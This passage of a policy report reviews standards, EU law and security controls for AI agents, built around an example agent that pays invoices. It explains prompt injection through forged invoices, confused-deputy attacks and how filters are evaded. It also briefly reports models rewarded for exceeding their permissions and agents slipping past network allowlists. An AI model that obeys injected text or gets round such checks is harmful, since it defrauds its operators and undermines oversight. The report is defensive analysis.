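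ISO/IEC is developing a separate logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. In October 2024 its AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024), settled the standard's scope, which includes requirements for how AI systems structure information about events. A common structure would make logs easier to compare, but it would help with disputes over payments only if another document required companies to record each payment.

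### STAR for AI and AIUC-1

Two newer schemes are more specific. STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and uses a long list of security controls called the AI Controls Matrix. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and focuses on agents used in business. The table summarizes a comparison by Trout and colleagues.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
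|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | ISO and IEC | US government institute | Cloud Security Alliance | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company |
| First release | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Subject | Management of any machine-learning system | Risks of any machine-learning system | Mainly security of systems that use language models | Security, safety and reliability of agents in companies |
| Technical detail | Little | Moderate, as suggestions | High | High |
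| Tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required, with set benchmarks, every quarter |
| Certificate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revision of the text | Probably every five years | Every few years | Unknown | Every quarter |

The entry on tests for ISO/IEC 42001 slightly overstates what the standard requires, because the testing control is in the annex and a company may leave it out if it can justify doing so.

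Suppose the invoice agent cannot read an account number and makes one up. AIUC-1 has a control specifically for such invented content. It prescribes technical safeguards, such as filters that compare the model's output with its sources, and an outside tester must confirm that the system performs well enough. NIST's profile names the problem and recommends safeguards. The AI Controls Matrix has a general control on checking outputs, which would cover invented ones, and offers further resources without prescribing safeguards. ISO/IEC 42001 only requires, in general terms, that tests be defined and documented, and does not mention the problem by name.

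AIUC-1's quarterly tests suit a product whose model and tools keep changing, but the scheme contains no controls for model providers or cloud providers. When the provider runs a web search on its own servers, as Anthropic does with some tools, the scheme doesn't cover that part of the invoice agent's work. Nor can any certificate establish whether a particular use is acceptable. Trout and colleagues themselves note that the same model with the same safeguards poses a very different risk when it trades for a brokerage than when it summarises documents for a law firm.

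Their comparison calls for some caution because the lead author works for the company that owns AIUC-1. The report discloses this and says three of its authors work there, though its author list shows four with that affiliation. It also recommends that insurers reward customers who adopt robust standards for agents, which would help sell AIUC-1. However, the authors used the same criteria for all four documents, and they acknowledge drawbacks of AIUC-1, which they call rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target".

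Other issuers have financial interests too. Cloud and security companies belong to the Cloud Security Alliance, and certificates help them sell their products. Standards bodies sell their documents (even the draft on human oversight costs at least 74.40 euros in Germany), and auditors charge for certificates. NIST sells neither certificates nor insurance, but its framework has no pass-or-fail tests.

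### What carries over from functional safety

Engineers have written standards for dangerous automatic equipment for decades. The most general, IEC 61508, covers the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, including those that run software. Engineers first identify a hazard and specify a safety function, for example "if the pressure exceeds ten bar, open the valve within two seconds". They then assign the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. For a function that rarely has to act, level 2 means a probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 each time the hazard arises. The level determines which design rules and tests apply.

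"Pay the invoices that came in today" is not a function in this sense. Nobody has specified the right response to every possible invoice, and doing so would remove much of the reason for using a language model. Failure rates are also harder to apply to an agent. A valve that fails once in 500 demands fails more or less at random, but a forged invoice that fools the agent once will probably fool it again, and the forger can send it to every company with a similar agent. A failure rate measured on last month's honest invoices would be little help in estimating that risk.

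The method fits a limiter outside the model much better. Ordinary software can carry out a specified function such as "Reject any order above 5,000 euros, and any order to an account that no person has approved", and engineers can test every branch. IEC 61508 concerns harm to people, property and the environment, so a payment limiter would use the method without falling under the standard. The limiter would stop a payment to an invented account number, but not a 3,000-euro payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

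UL 4600, first published in 2020, is closer to what an agent needs. It covers autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles, and requires a safety case but lets the developer choose the technology. The developer must also keep checking after release whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. For an agent that changes after assessment, this is much better than a one-time approval.

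The safety case depends on a description of the operating environment, such as the road types, speeds and weather a vehicle will meet. The invoice company can describe the bank's interface and its own accounting software in similar detail, but not the mailbox or the web, because anyone can add to them. Roads are also unpredictable, and ISO/IEC 42001 uses autonomous driving as its example of an environment so varied that performance becomes uncertain. An invoice agent has the further problem that some of the text it receives will be intended to deceive it, which is true of very little that a car meets on the road.

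An operator can restrict the agent's environment. If the agent may look up suppliers only in an official company register and read only invoices that an employee has forwarded, much more of UL 4600 applies, but the agent handles fewer cases by itself.

### The case for leaving it general

A good reply to most of these complaints is that ISO/IEC 42001 was never meant to be a technical specification. According to its introduction, it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and organisations are expected to draw on other frameworks, other standards and their own experience. The annex of guidance is presented as a starting point. No single payment limit would suit a hospital, a games studio and the invoice company, and most organisations that use the standard have no agent that makes payments.

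Too much detail in a standard can also do harm. In a variant of Koch and Wellbrock's purchasing example, a crude rule blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one that the company needs in an emergency. Koch and Wellbrock would reserve automatic blocks for rules that software can check before the action and apply without much interpretation. A spending threshold qualifies, but "treat suppliers fairly" does not and needs human review. A committee that revises its text every five years would struggle to decide which rules to automate for each new kind of tool.

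Electrical safety shows how a general rule and a technical standard can work together. Trout and colleagues recount that UL, the organisation behind UL 4600, began in 1894, when property insurers were worried about fires from electrical equipment. In 1996 it introduced a standard for arc-fault interrupters, devices that cut the power when damaged wiring starts to spark, and in 1999 the US electrical code began requiring them. The code did not have to describe how an interrupter works because the product standard already did, and a laboratory could test against that standard. Residential fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other things changed in those years, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the interrupters.

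ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent link for tool calls. It requires the invoice company to choose suitable controls, and the company may decide that a monthly check of supplier statements is enough. Its certificate will look the same as that of a competitor whose software checks every payment before sending it. The statement of applicability should show at least part of the difference, but the company only has to make its controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". A bank that wants to know how payments are checked would have to ask for that statement, and then for evidence that the controls listed in it work.

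## Does the EU AI Act cover AI agents?

The EU AI Act covers AI agents but places few requirements on most of them. It has no category for agents and treats them as AI systems, usually built on a general-purpose model. Its most demanding rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, and a system's risk class depends on its purpose rather than on how much it can do without approval. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. The invoice agent can send the company's money to a fraudster, but it probably isn't high-risk, because the Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. In the overview of agent types by Nannini and colleagues, a finance agent is high-risk only when it helps judge creditworthiness.

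A few rules still apply to the invoice agent. The Act bans AI systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since 2 August 2026, it has also required that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, so a supplier who gets an emailed question from the agent should learn that an AI system sent it. Neither rule affects whether the agent pays the right account.

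### One agent, several duty-holders

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. A system is what people actually use, which here means the model together with its harness, tools and instructions. Suppose a software firm builds the invoice agent on a model from a developer such as Anthropic and sells it to the company. Three parties then have a role under the Act:

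- The model developer must supply technical documentation, respect copyright in training and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for large-scale dangers, reduce them and protect the model against theft.
- The software firm is the provider of the system. If the agent is high-risk, the firm must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and it has to take the model's known weaknesses into account.
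- The company is the deployer. It has to monitor a high-risk agent and keep its logs.

A company that builds its own agent is both the agent's provider and its deployer. It becomes the provider of the underlying model only if it retrains that model heavily. The Commission's non-binding threshold for heavy retraining is a third of the computing power used in the original training.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) think in *Regulating AI Agents* that this division suits agents badly. The deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, so it perhaps has the most control over what the agent does, but its duties are light. The model developer cannot foresee all those choices. The developer must give firms that build on its model a "good understanding" of the model's abilities and limits, but those firms have few ways to demand more detail.

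*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, divides supervision along similar lines. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, with some exceptions, agents from the same company or corporate group as the model. If OpenAI sells an agent built on its own model, the AI Office supervises both. If a software firm builds the invoice agent on that model, a national authority supervises the agent and the AI Office supervises the model. After a failure, the two authorities may first have to work out whether the model or the harness caused it.

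### The Code of Practice for models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter explains how developers of models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the Act, and it deals with agents more directly than the Act does. Developers who follow it assess at least four dangers: harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, help with cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They test the model with tools and surrounding software attached, and outside evaluators take part. If the risk is unacceptable once a safety margin is included, they have to restrict or withhold the release.

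The tests therefore come fairly close to how people use the model. But they look for large-scale dangers, and a tendency to pay the occasional forged invoice would hardly count as one. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Code's safeguards suit single harmful requests better than an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies during a long task. Risks that arise only between agents are even harder to address, as OpenAI's agents showed when they coordinated through a message board. Two of the same writers, Gardhouse and Oueslati, note in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that the Code acknowledges such risks but leaves open how to reduce them and whether the model developer is responsible for doing so.

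The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. The recitals of the European Union's Omnibus expressly rule out a presumption of conformity for developers who follow the Code, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that there is one. Developers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far worked mainly through technical talks with companies and expects to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

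### What a high-risk agent has to satisfy

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to give them content.

| Article | What it requires | Draft standard | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Continuous risk management throughout the system's life | prEN 18228 | Covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or information |
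| 12 | Automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable | prEN 18229-1 | A useful log needs tool calls, approvals and results as well as the model's text |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor and interrupt the system | prEN 18229-1 | An interruption does not undo an action |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | prEN 18229-2; prEN 18282 for cybersecurity | Open-ended tasks may have no single right answer |
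| 17 | A quality management system | prEN 18286 | Has to keep track of an agent that changes after assessment |

The objection to Article 15 is stronger for some tasks than others. Gardhouse and colleagues use the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities conflict. The invoice agent has a much clearer target because an account number is either right or wrong, so accuracy is a sensible measure for that part of its work, at least when the invoices are genuine.

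The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, looks much like ISO/IEC 42001, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will not replace it. CEN-CENELEC has confirmed that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality-management requirements. According to Nannini and colleagues, the difference is that the European draft deals with risk to people outside the provider, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation. This slightly overstates the contrast, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of effects on individuals and society.

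The drafts were already late in early 2026, and the committee still had to deal with more than 400 requests to reconsider the risk-management draft. To save time, CEN-CENELEC allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote. In May, Gardhouse and Oueslati still gave late 2026 as the expected date for the finished standards. The Omnibus, adopted in July, cites the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

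Guidance on agents is spread across several documents. The fullest official answer is the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a short entry on the Act's help site. It confirms that the existing definitions of systems and models cover agents, and that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a systemic risk. It also describes the Commission's thinking on agents as "only preliminary". Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that the final transparency guidelines contain wording aimed at agents. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists "complex or agentic systems" among the topics of the draft high-risk guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 June. None of this guidance specifies which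 actions need approval or how much an agent may change before it needs a new assessment.

### One stated purpose, many possible uses

Suppose the sales staff notice that the invoice agent can read email, search the web and open the accounts, so they ask it to decide which private customers may pay later. Its model and tools haven't changed, but it now assesses people's creditworthiness, which is a high-risk use.

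The company has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, because Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. Under the amended Act, the software firm must then help with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The firm has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk use. In that case, a new instruction typed by sales staff could give the company all of a provider's duties without any right to the firm's help.

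The software firm cannot avoid the high-risk class by describing its system vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

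This closes the easiest loophole, but the test depends mostly on the provider's documents. A firm that consistently describes its product as an invoice agent can probably keep it out of the high-risk class, even if its tools could also be used for credit checks. Under the draft's general principles, the provider should state clear limits in all its materials but does not have to build them into the tools. Nannini and colleagues recommend both contractual and technical restrictions for general-purpose agent platforms, which would protect the customer better. For example, an invoice agent that could open only supplier records would be of little use for checking private customers' credit.

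Splitting the work among several agents may not help a provider avoid the high-risk classification either. According to the commentary *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification*, the draft treats a coordinating agent and its helpers as one high-risk system if they work together towards a high-risk decision. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

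### Actions that nobody can take back

Article 14 relies on a person being able to stop the system when they see something going wrong. Gardhouse and Oueslati object that an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no safe state to return to. For example, stopping the invoice agent would not reverse a payment the bank has already accepted.

Nannini and colleagues distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening while they happen and monitoring the system continuously. They consider later review insufficient for payments, emails to outsiders and changes to live databases if the irreversible result would leave an unacceptable risk. In those cases, somebody must be able to approve or refuse the action before it happens.

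That condition gives the provider considerable discretion. Article 14 requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate", which depends largely on the provider's own assessment of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A company that pays 14,000 euros to a stranger has suffered a loss, but probably not the kind that the article mainly protects against. So even if the invoice agent were high-risk, its provider might be able to argue that ordinary payments need no prior approval.

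Nannini and colleagues propose software that tracks which steps depend on one another, so that an agent waiting for approval of one step can continue with those that don't depend on it. If one invoice shows a new account number, the agent would hold that payment and process the other invoices. When the finance director approves the payment, the software would check the circumstances again before sending it. This would make approvals less disruptive, but not necessarily more careful. Nannini and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholar Fink that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that no person could realistically have prevented.

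They also argue that instructing a model to respect oversight is not enough, because training may have rewarded it for evading oversight. OpenAI's review of its research model supports this argument, as it found training runs in which the model received credit for exceeding its permissions. The approval step therefore has to be in software that the model cannot change.

### When has an agent become a different product?

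Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider carries out a conformity assessment to check whether it meets the requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

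This definition works well for a new version of a program but is harder to apply to an agent that adapts while it runs. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases.

An agent may choose between tools on a documented list, use what it has read earlier in the same session or look up documents. Such adaptation does not count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. For example, the assessor would already expect an agent to open a supplier's website when an invoice lacks an address.

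Continued learning is different because it changes the model itself. If the provider retrains the model on each month's corrected payments, the agent in June differs slightly from the one the provider assessed in January. Any resulting change in behaviour may be a substantial modification unless the first assessment covered this learning.

The hardest case is drift that nobody foresaw. An agent with a permanent memory might note that one supplier often changes banks and gradually stop treating new account numbers as suspicious, or it might combine two permitted tools in a way that no one tested. Nobody has released an update, and there may be no single day on which the agent became a different product. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules does not help much. Its test for software changes has three conditions: an update altered the product's functions in a way that the first risk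 assessment did not anticipate, the hazard changed or the risk grew, and someone then supplied the modified product or put it into service. Drift may meet the second condition without anything that looks like a new supply.

A provider can make the question easier to answer by saving versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules at fixed intervals and comparing its behaviour with that at assessment, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. A change beyond a set limit would trigger a review. For the invoice agent, the provider could replay the same hundred test invoices every week with the current memory and tool list. This would show if the agent had stopped questioning new account numbers, as long as some of the test invoices contained them, but it would miss changes in behaviour that only unusual invoices trigger. The Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, according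 to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

### Two views of how well the Act fits

Nannini and colleagues quote a 2025 report by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, as concluding that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and Oueslati, who both work at the non-profit, argue that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Part of their argument is that Article 9 leaves out risks that a provider cannot reasonably reduce through design or information, which may exclude some harm that emerges only when an agent interacts with the outside world. They also argue that Article 15 mentions robustness mainly in the sense of backups and fail-safes for technical faults. The Europe policy committee of the ACM, an association of computing professionals, reached a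 similar conclusion about EU rules, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025).

Nannini and colleagues have more confidence in the text of the Act. They read it as already covering agents, because it regulates what a system does rather than how engineers built it. They conclude, more harshly, that a high-risk agent may not go on the market if its behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. The provider must be able to show that the system still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging, which is impossible if the drift is untraceable.

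Both camps nevertheless think that providers lack workable standards for agents. The Future Society's forecast predates the January 2026 drafts that Nannini and colleagues used. They report that the drafts take account of a system's autonomy and, for cybersecurity, its access to tools. However, most of the drafts were confidential, so outsiders could not check how thoroughly they do this.

Nannini and colleagues' argument about drift is persuasive, because a provider cannot promise that an agent stays within limits if it cannot tell when the agent leaves them. But their conclusion applies to fewer agents than it seems to. A high-risk agent with a fixed list of tools, no memory between sessions and locked skill files would avoid much of the problem. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties after the paper appeared in April 2026, so an agent that could not meet them today is not yet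 in breach.

An inspector might not stop such an agent later, either. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body. Providers of other systems assess themselves. A provider that missed drift, or chose not to look for it, could declare its agent compliant and sell it until a supervisory authority investigated.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

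The Cyber Resilience Act may cover some agents that the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. It sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", including standalone software that connects to a device or network. An invoice agent that the software firm sells as a program to install would be covered. One that customers use only through a website might not be, and one that the company builds purely for itself would not be, because it never goes on the market.

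The general standards planned under this law mainly cover conventional security, such as access control, safe default settings and the handling of vulnerabilities. They do not deal with prompt injection. The plans include no standard for agents as a product type, and the group writing the standard for browsers agreed to exclude browsers with agent functions. Thirteen of the fourteen general standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the law applies in full.

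A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's security requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. If the declaration covers only conventional security, the manufacturer might still have to address prompt injection separately under Article 15 of the AI Act.

Security requirements also don't address mistakes an agent makes when nobody has attacked it. If the invoice agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, the Cyber Resilience Act offers little protection. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the EU's general product safety law probably does not cover standalone software either. Leaving aside liability after damage occurs, they find no EU law that requires safe behaviour in normal use before an agent goes on sale, if the agent is neither high-risk nor part of a physical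 product.

### The dates after the Omnibus

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the high-risk duties but left most of the others in place.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content; existing generative systems have four more months to start marking their output |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
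| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit checks; previously 2 August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act in full |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices; previously 2 August 2027 |

High-risk systems already on the market at the cut-off date get a further exemption. Under the European Union's Omnibus, a provider may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

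This raises the problem of drift again for agents. The provider of a recruitment agent could launch it shortly before the cut-off, then add skill files, memory and new tools. Each addition might change how the agent treats applicants. The provider would have good reason to call these additions ordinary use rather than a change in design, and no settled test yet exists for distinguishing the two.

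## Can security standards keep an agent within its permissions?

Security standards can do a good deal to stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but much less to stop it from misusing the permissions it needs. The invoice agent has to be able to pay suppliers. If it pays a fraudster because of a forged invoice, the bank receives an ordinary payment order with a valid key, and the agent has broken no access rule. Software outside the model can catch many such payments. Most current guidance recommends such software, but little of it requires anyone to install the software or explains how to test it.

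### Permission in a stranger's hands

Ordinary access control checks who is making a request and whether that person or program is allowed to make it. Without this check, a mistake by an agent that handles invoices, for example, could affect the payroll or the customer database. Security engineers also apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs.

Suppose a stranger emails an invoice containing text written to steer the model. The agent reads it and pays the stranger. The stranger has no login or bank key and never entered the company's systems, but the agent has the key and is allowed to use it. Engineers call such a program a "confused deputy" because someone with less authority gets it to use its authority for them. The log shows a normal payment made under the agent's usual account.

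*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a similar case. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, then exploits the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate, which delays discovery.

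In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file. An employee outside the IT group asks it to install a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The attack requires only an ordinary request from someone who shouldn't be making it, with no hidden text.

Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in both examples, since an update agent doesn't need to delete logs. The invoice agent is a harder case because the fraudster exploits the permission that the job requires.

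### Why a model confuses text with instructions

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains prompt injection by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types part of a command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which executes it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database treats the name as a name, whatever it contains.

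A language model has no strict separation between instructions and data. The operator's instructions, an invoice and a supplier's web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and it predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can make attacks harder by marking the invoice as data and training the model to give priority to the operator. But the marks are part of the same input, and the priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails.

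David C therefore considers a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as reliably as SQL injection. He advises limiting what a confused model can do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

Filters don't solve the problem either. One that blocks known phrases fails when an attacker rewords them, and no list can cover every rewording. A classifier, a second model trained to recognise attacks, copes better with new wording but still misses some attacks. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, recommends using classifiers in addition to fixed limits and warns against relying on detection alone. Classifiers are attractive mainly because they can run in the background, although each legitimate invoice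 they flag by mistake takes up somebody's time.

### What a success rate of 1% means

Suppose a hostile invoice fools the agent 1% of the time, and a fraudster sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, this chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

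A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds to about 9.5%. That is a big improvement, but a fraudster can easily email 1,000 invoices, which brings the risk back to 63%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. A fraudster who learns from each failure will probably succeed more often than the formula predicts, but the formula can overstate the risk from one who never changes anything. Suppose the 1% is an average over 100 companies, one of which always pays a particular fraudulent invoice while the other 99 never do. Sending that invoice 100 times to one company picked at random still has only a 1% chance of success. Sending it once to each company is certain to produce one payment, and the fraudster can then return to the company that paid.

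Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice an attack. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may leave traces while doing so. Logging helps only if someone acts on the warnings, which did not happen at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

Any measured attack success rate depends heavily on the test. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that results can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real deployments. The Frontier Model Forum adds that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark. To interpret a rate, the invoice company would need to know the number of attempts, whether the attackers could adapt, and which harness the agent ran in. It would also need to know how many honest invoices the agent still paid, because an agent could resist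 every attack by refusing all payments. A standard that only required "no more than 1% successful attacks" would leave all of this to the tester.

### Limits outside the model

A check outside the model examines the tool call, not the reasoning behind it, so it works the same way whether a forged invoice deceived the model, the model misread an honest one, or the model took too much initiative. This matters because most of the incidents of 2026 involved no hostile text. Nannini and colleagues treat minimising privileges outside the model as one of the main cybersecurity problems that agents raise under the AI Act. They expect the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, to address where in a system such limits belong.

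The most basic measure is to check each action just before it happens. *Careful adoption* recommends a central "policy decision point", software that approves or refuses every request. Its example of a customer-support agent shows why the timing matters. The system checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored answer, so when an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still use sensitive account functions that should have needed a new check.

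For the invoice agent, the policy software could confirm that the supplier is still approved on the day of payment. Somebody must write the rules and keep them up to date, and payments stop if the policy software fails.

The invoice agent can also edit the supplier list, a design flaw that such a check would not fix. If a malicious invoice causes the agent to add a new supplier and then pay it, the payment will pass the check. The list works as a permission, so the agent must not be able to change it alone. The agencies recommend that agents never modify their own privileges, and an auditor should probably interpret that rule to include the supplier list.

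#### Separating the text from the choice of action

A second approach keeps strangers' text out of the agent's decisions about what to do. David C relays a principle from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a stranger who emails a company cannot make payments, so a model reading that email should not be able to make them either.

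The company could follow this principle by dividing the job. One model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns only a supplier number, an account number, an amount and a due date. Ordinary software compares these with the company's records, and a separate component sends the payment. Text in the invoice can no longer make the agent search the mailbox or edit the supplier list, because the model that reads it can do neither.

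CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, is more general. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules. For example, a rule might allow a payment order to use an account number from the supplier list but not one from an email. The Frontier Model Forum describes this protection as deterministic, meaning it does not depend on a model recognising an attack.

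That protection covers only what the rules specify. A forged invoice can't add a step to the program, but it can still contain a false amount, so the values need checks as well. Separation also makes the agent less flexible. If an honest supplier asks the company to split a payment over two months, the request should change what happens, but because it comes from outside, a strict design has to ignore it or pass it to a person.

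The Frontier Model Forum discusses a rougher proposal, that no agent should have all three elements of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The invoice agent has all three, and losing any one would make it less useful. The rule also protects mainly against data theft, so an agent with no private data could still pay a forged invoice.

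#### Limits on what a tool may do

Permission to use a tool is often too coarse. An agent that may send payments can send 40 euros to the stationery supplier or 400,000 euros to a stranger. Limits on the arguments of the tool call, such as a 5,000-euro cap and a list of approved accounts, are more precise. The software could also allow only one payment per invoice number.

Such rules are cheap to run and easy to explain, but they delay large invoices and payments to new suppliers. A cap of 5,000 euros per payment would still allow ten payments of 4,900 euros, or 49,000 euros in total, so the company also needs a daily limit. Ideally the bank enforces both limits, so that a fault in the company's own harness cannot remove them.

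#### Short-lived credentials

Temporary credentials would reduce the damage from thefts like the one at Hugging Face, since a key that expires after five minutes is of little use to somebody who steals it an hour later. They do little to prevent payment of the forged invoice, because the agent itself pays it while the key is valid.

They are more useful when combined with a check. The agencies recommend "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions. The invoice company could withhold the bank key until a payment has passed every check, then issue one that works only for that account and amount. The bank's interface would have to support this. The Frontier Model Forum points out that granting and revoking access for each task is awkward for recurring work, which is a large part of what people want agents for. For example, an overnight payment run would have to wait until morning if a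 person had to renew the access.

#### Network allowlists

An allowlist names the services an agent may contact and blocks the rest. The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several of that summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends denying connections by default where possible. An allowlist might let the invoice agent reach only the mailbox, the accounting software, the bank and an official company register. The agent then couldn't visit a new supplier's website, which may be the only place to find a current phone number.

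Some developers use a looser filter that stops agents from automatically opening addresses unless they are already publicly indexed. This prevents an attacker from stealing data by getting an agent to visit a specially made address that contains it. The filter would still allow a fake supplier site that a search engine has already indexed.

An agent may still get online through a service on the allowlist, as OpenAI's agents did through the package store. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. An allowlist on the company's network also does not cover web searches that the model's provider runs on its own servers.

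#### Human approval

For higher-risk uses, the NCSC's August advice recommends human oversight alongside technical controls, according to DIGIT. A person has to approve payments in advance.

If the company receives 100 invoices a day and a proper check takes two minutes, having a person check every invoice takes three hours and 20 minutes a day, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If one invoice in 2,000 is forged, the reviewer will see a forgery about once every 20 working days and approve almost everything in between. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who click through such requests create only an illusion of oversight.

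A better rule would require approval only for new account numbers and large amounts. If that leaves five payments a day, the reviewer needs ten minutes to check them and has a reason to look carefully. The risk moves to the payments that no longer need approval, where the automatic limits have to stop any bad ones.

The agencies recommend that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action requires approval. Otherwise, a malicious invoice could cause the model to skip approval. The reviewer should also see the actual order, including the account and amount that the bank will receive, because the model's summary may repeat the fraudster's false claims.

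The agencies also suggest using other agents as reviewers. Several agents would approve actions with moderate stakes, and a person would also have to approve those with high stakes. This takes less human time. But two agents that each miss 10% of forged invoices will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are independent, and two copies of the same model reading the same invoice may well make the same mistake.

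### Which guidance requires any of this?

*Careful adoption*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, has the most detailed list of controls, including checks on each request, temporary credentials, lists of approved tools and prior approval of high-impact actions. It is less precise about separating text from action, although it suggests distinct roles for agents that read, plan and act.

Some items in the guidance are specific enough to test. A tester can present an unregistered key and see whether the system denies access, or try to change a log from the agent's account. Other items, such as "robust input validation", depend on the tester's opinion. All of them are recommended best practices, with no pass mark and no duty to follow them.

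Near the beginning of the document, the agencies give their most restrictive advice, which is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers without approval is unlikely to qualify. But finance agents commonly trigger payments, so companies that use them will often need the controls described later in the document.

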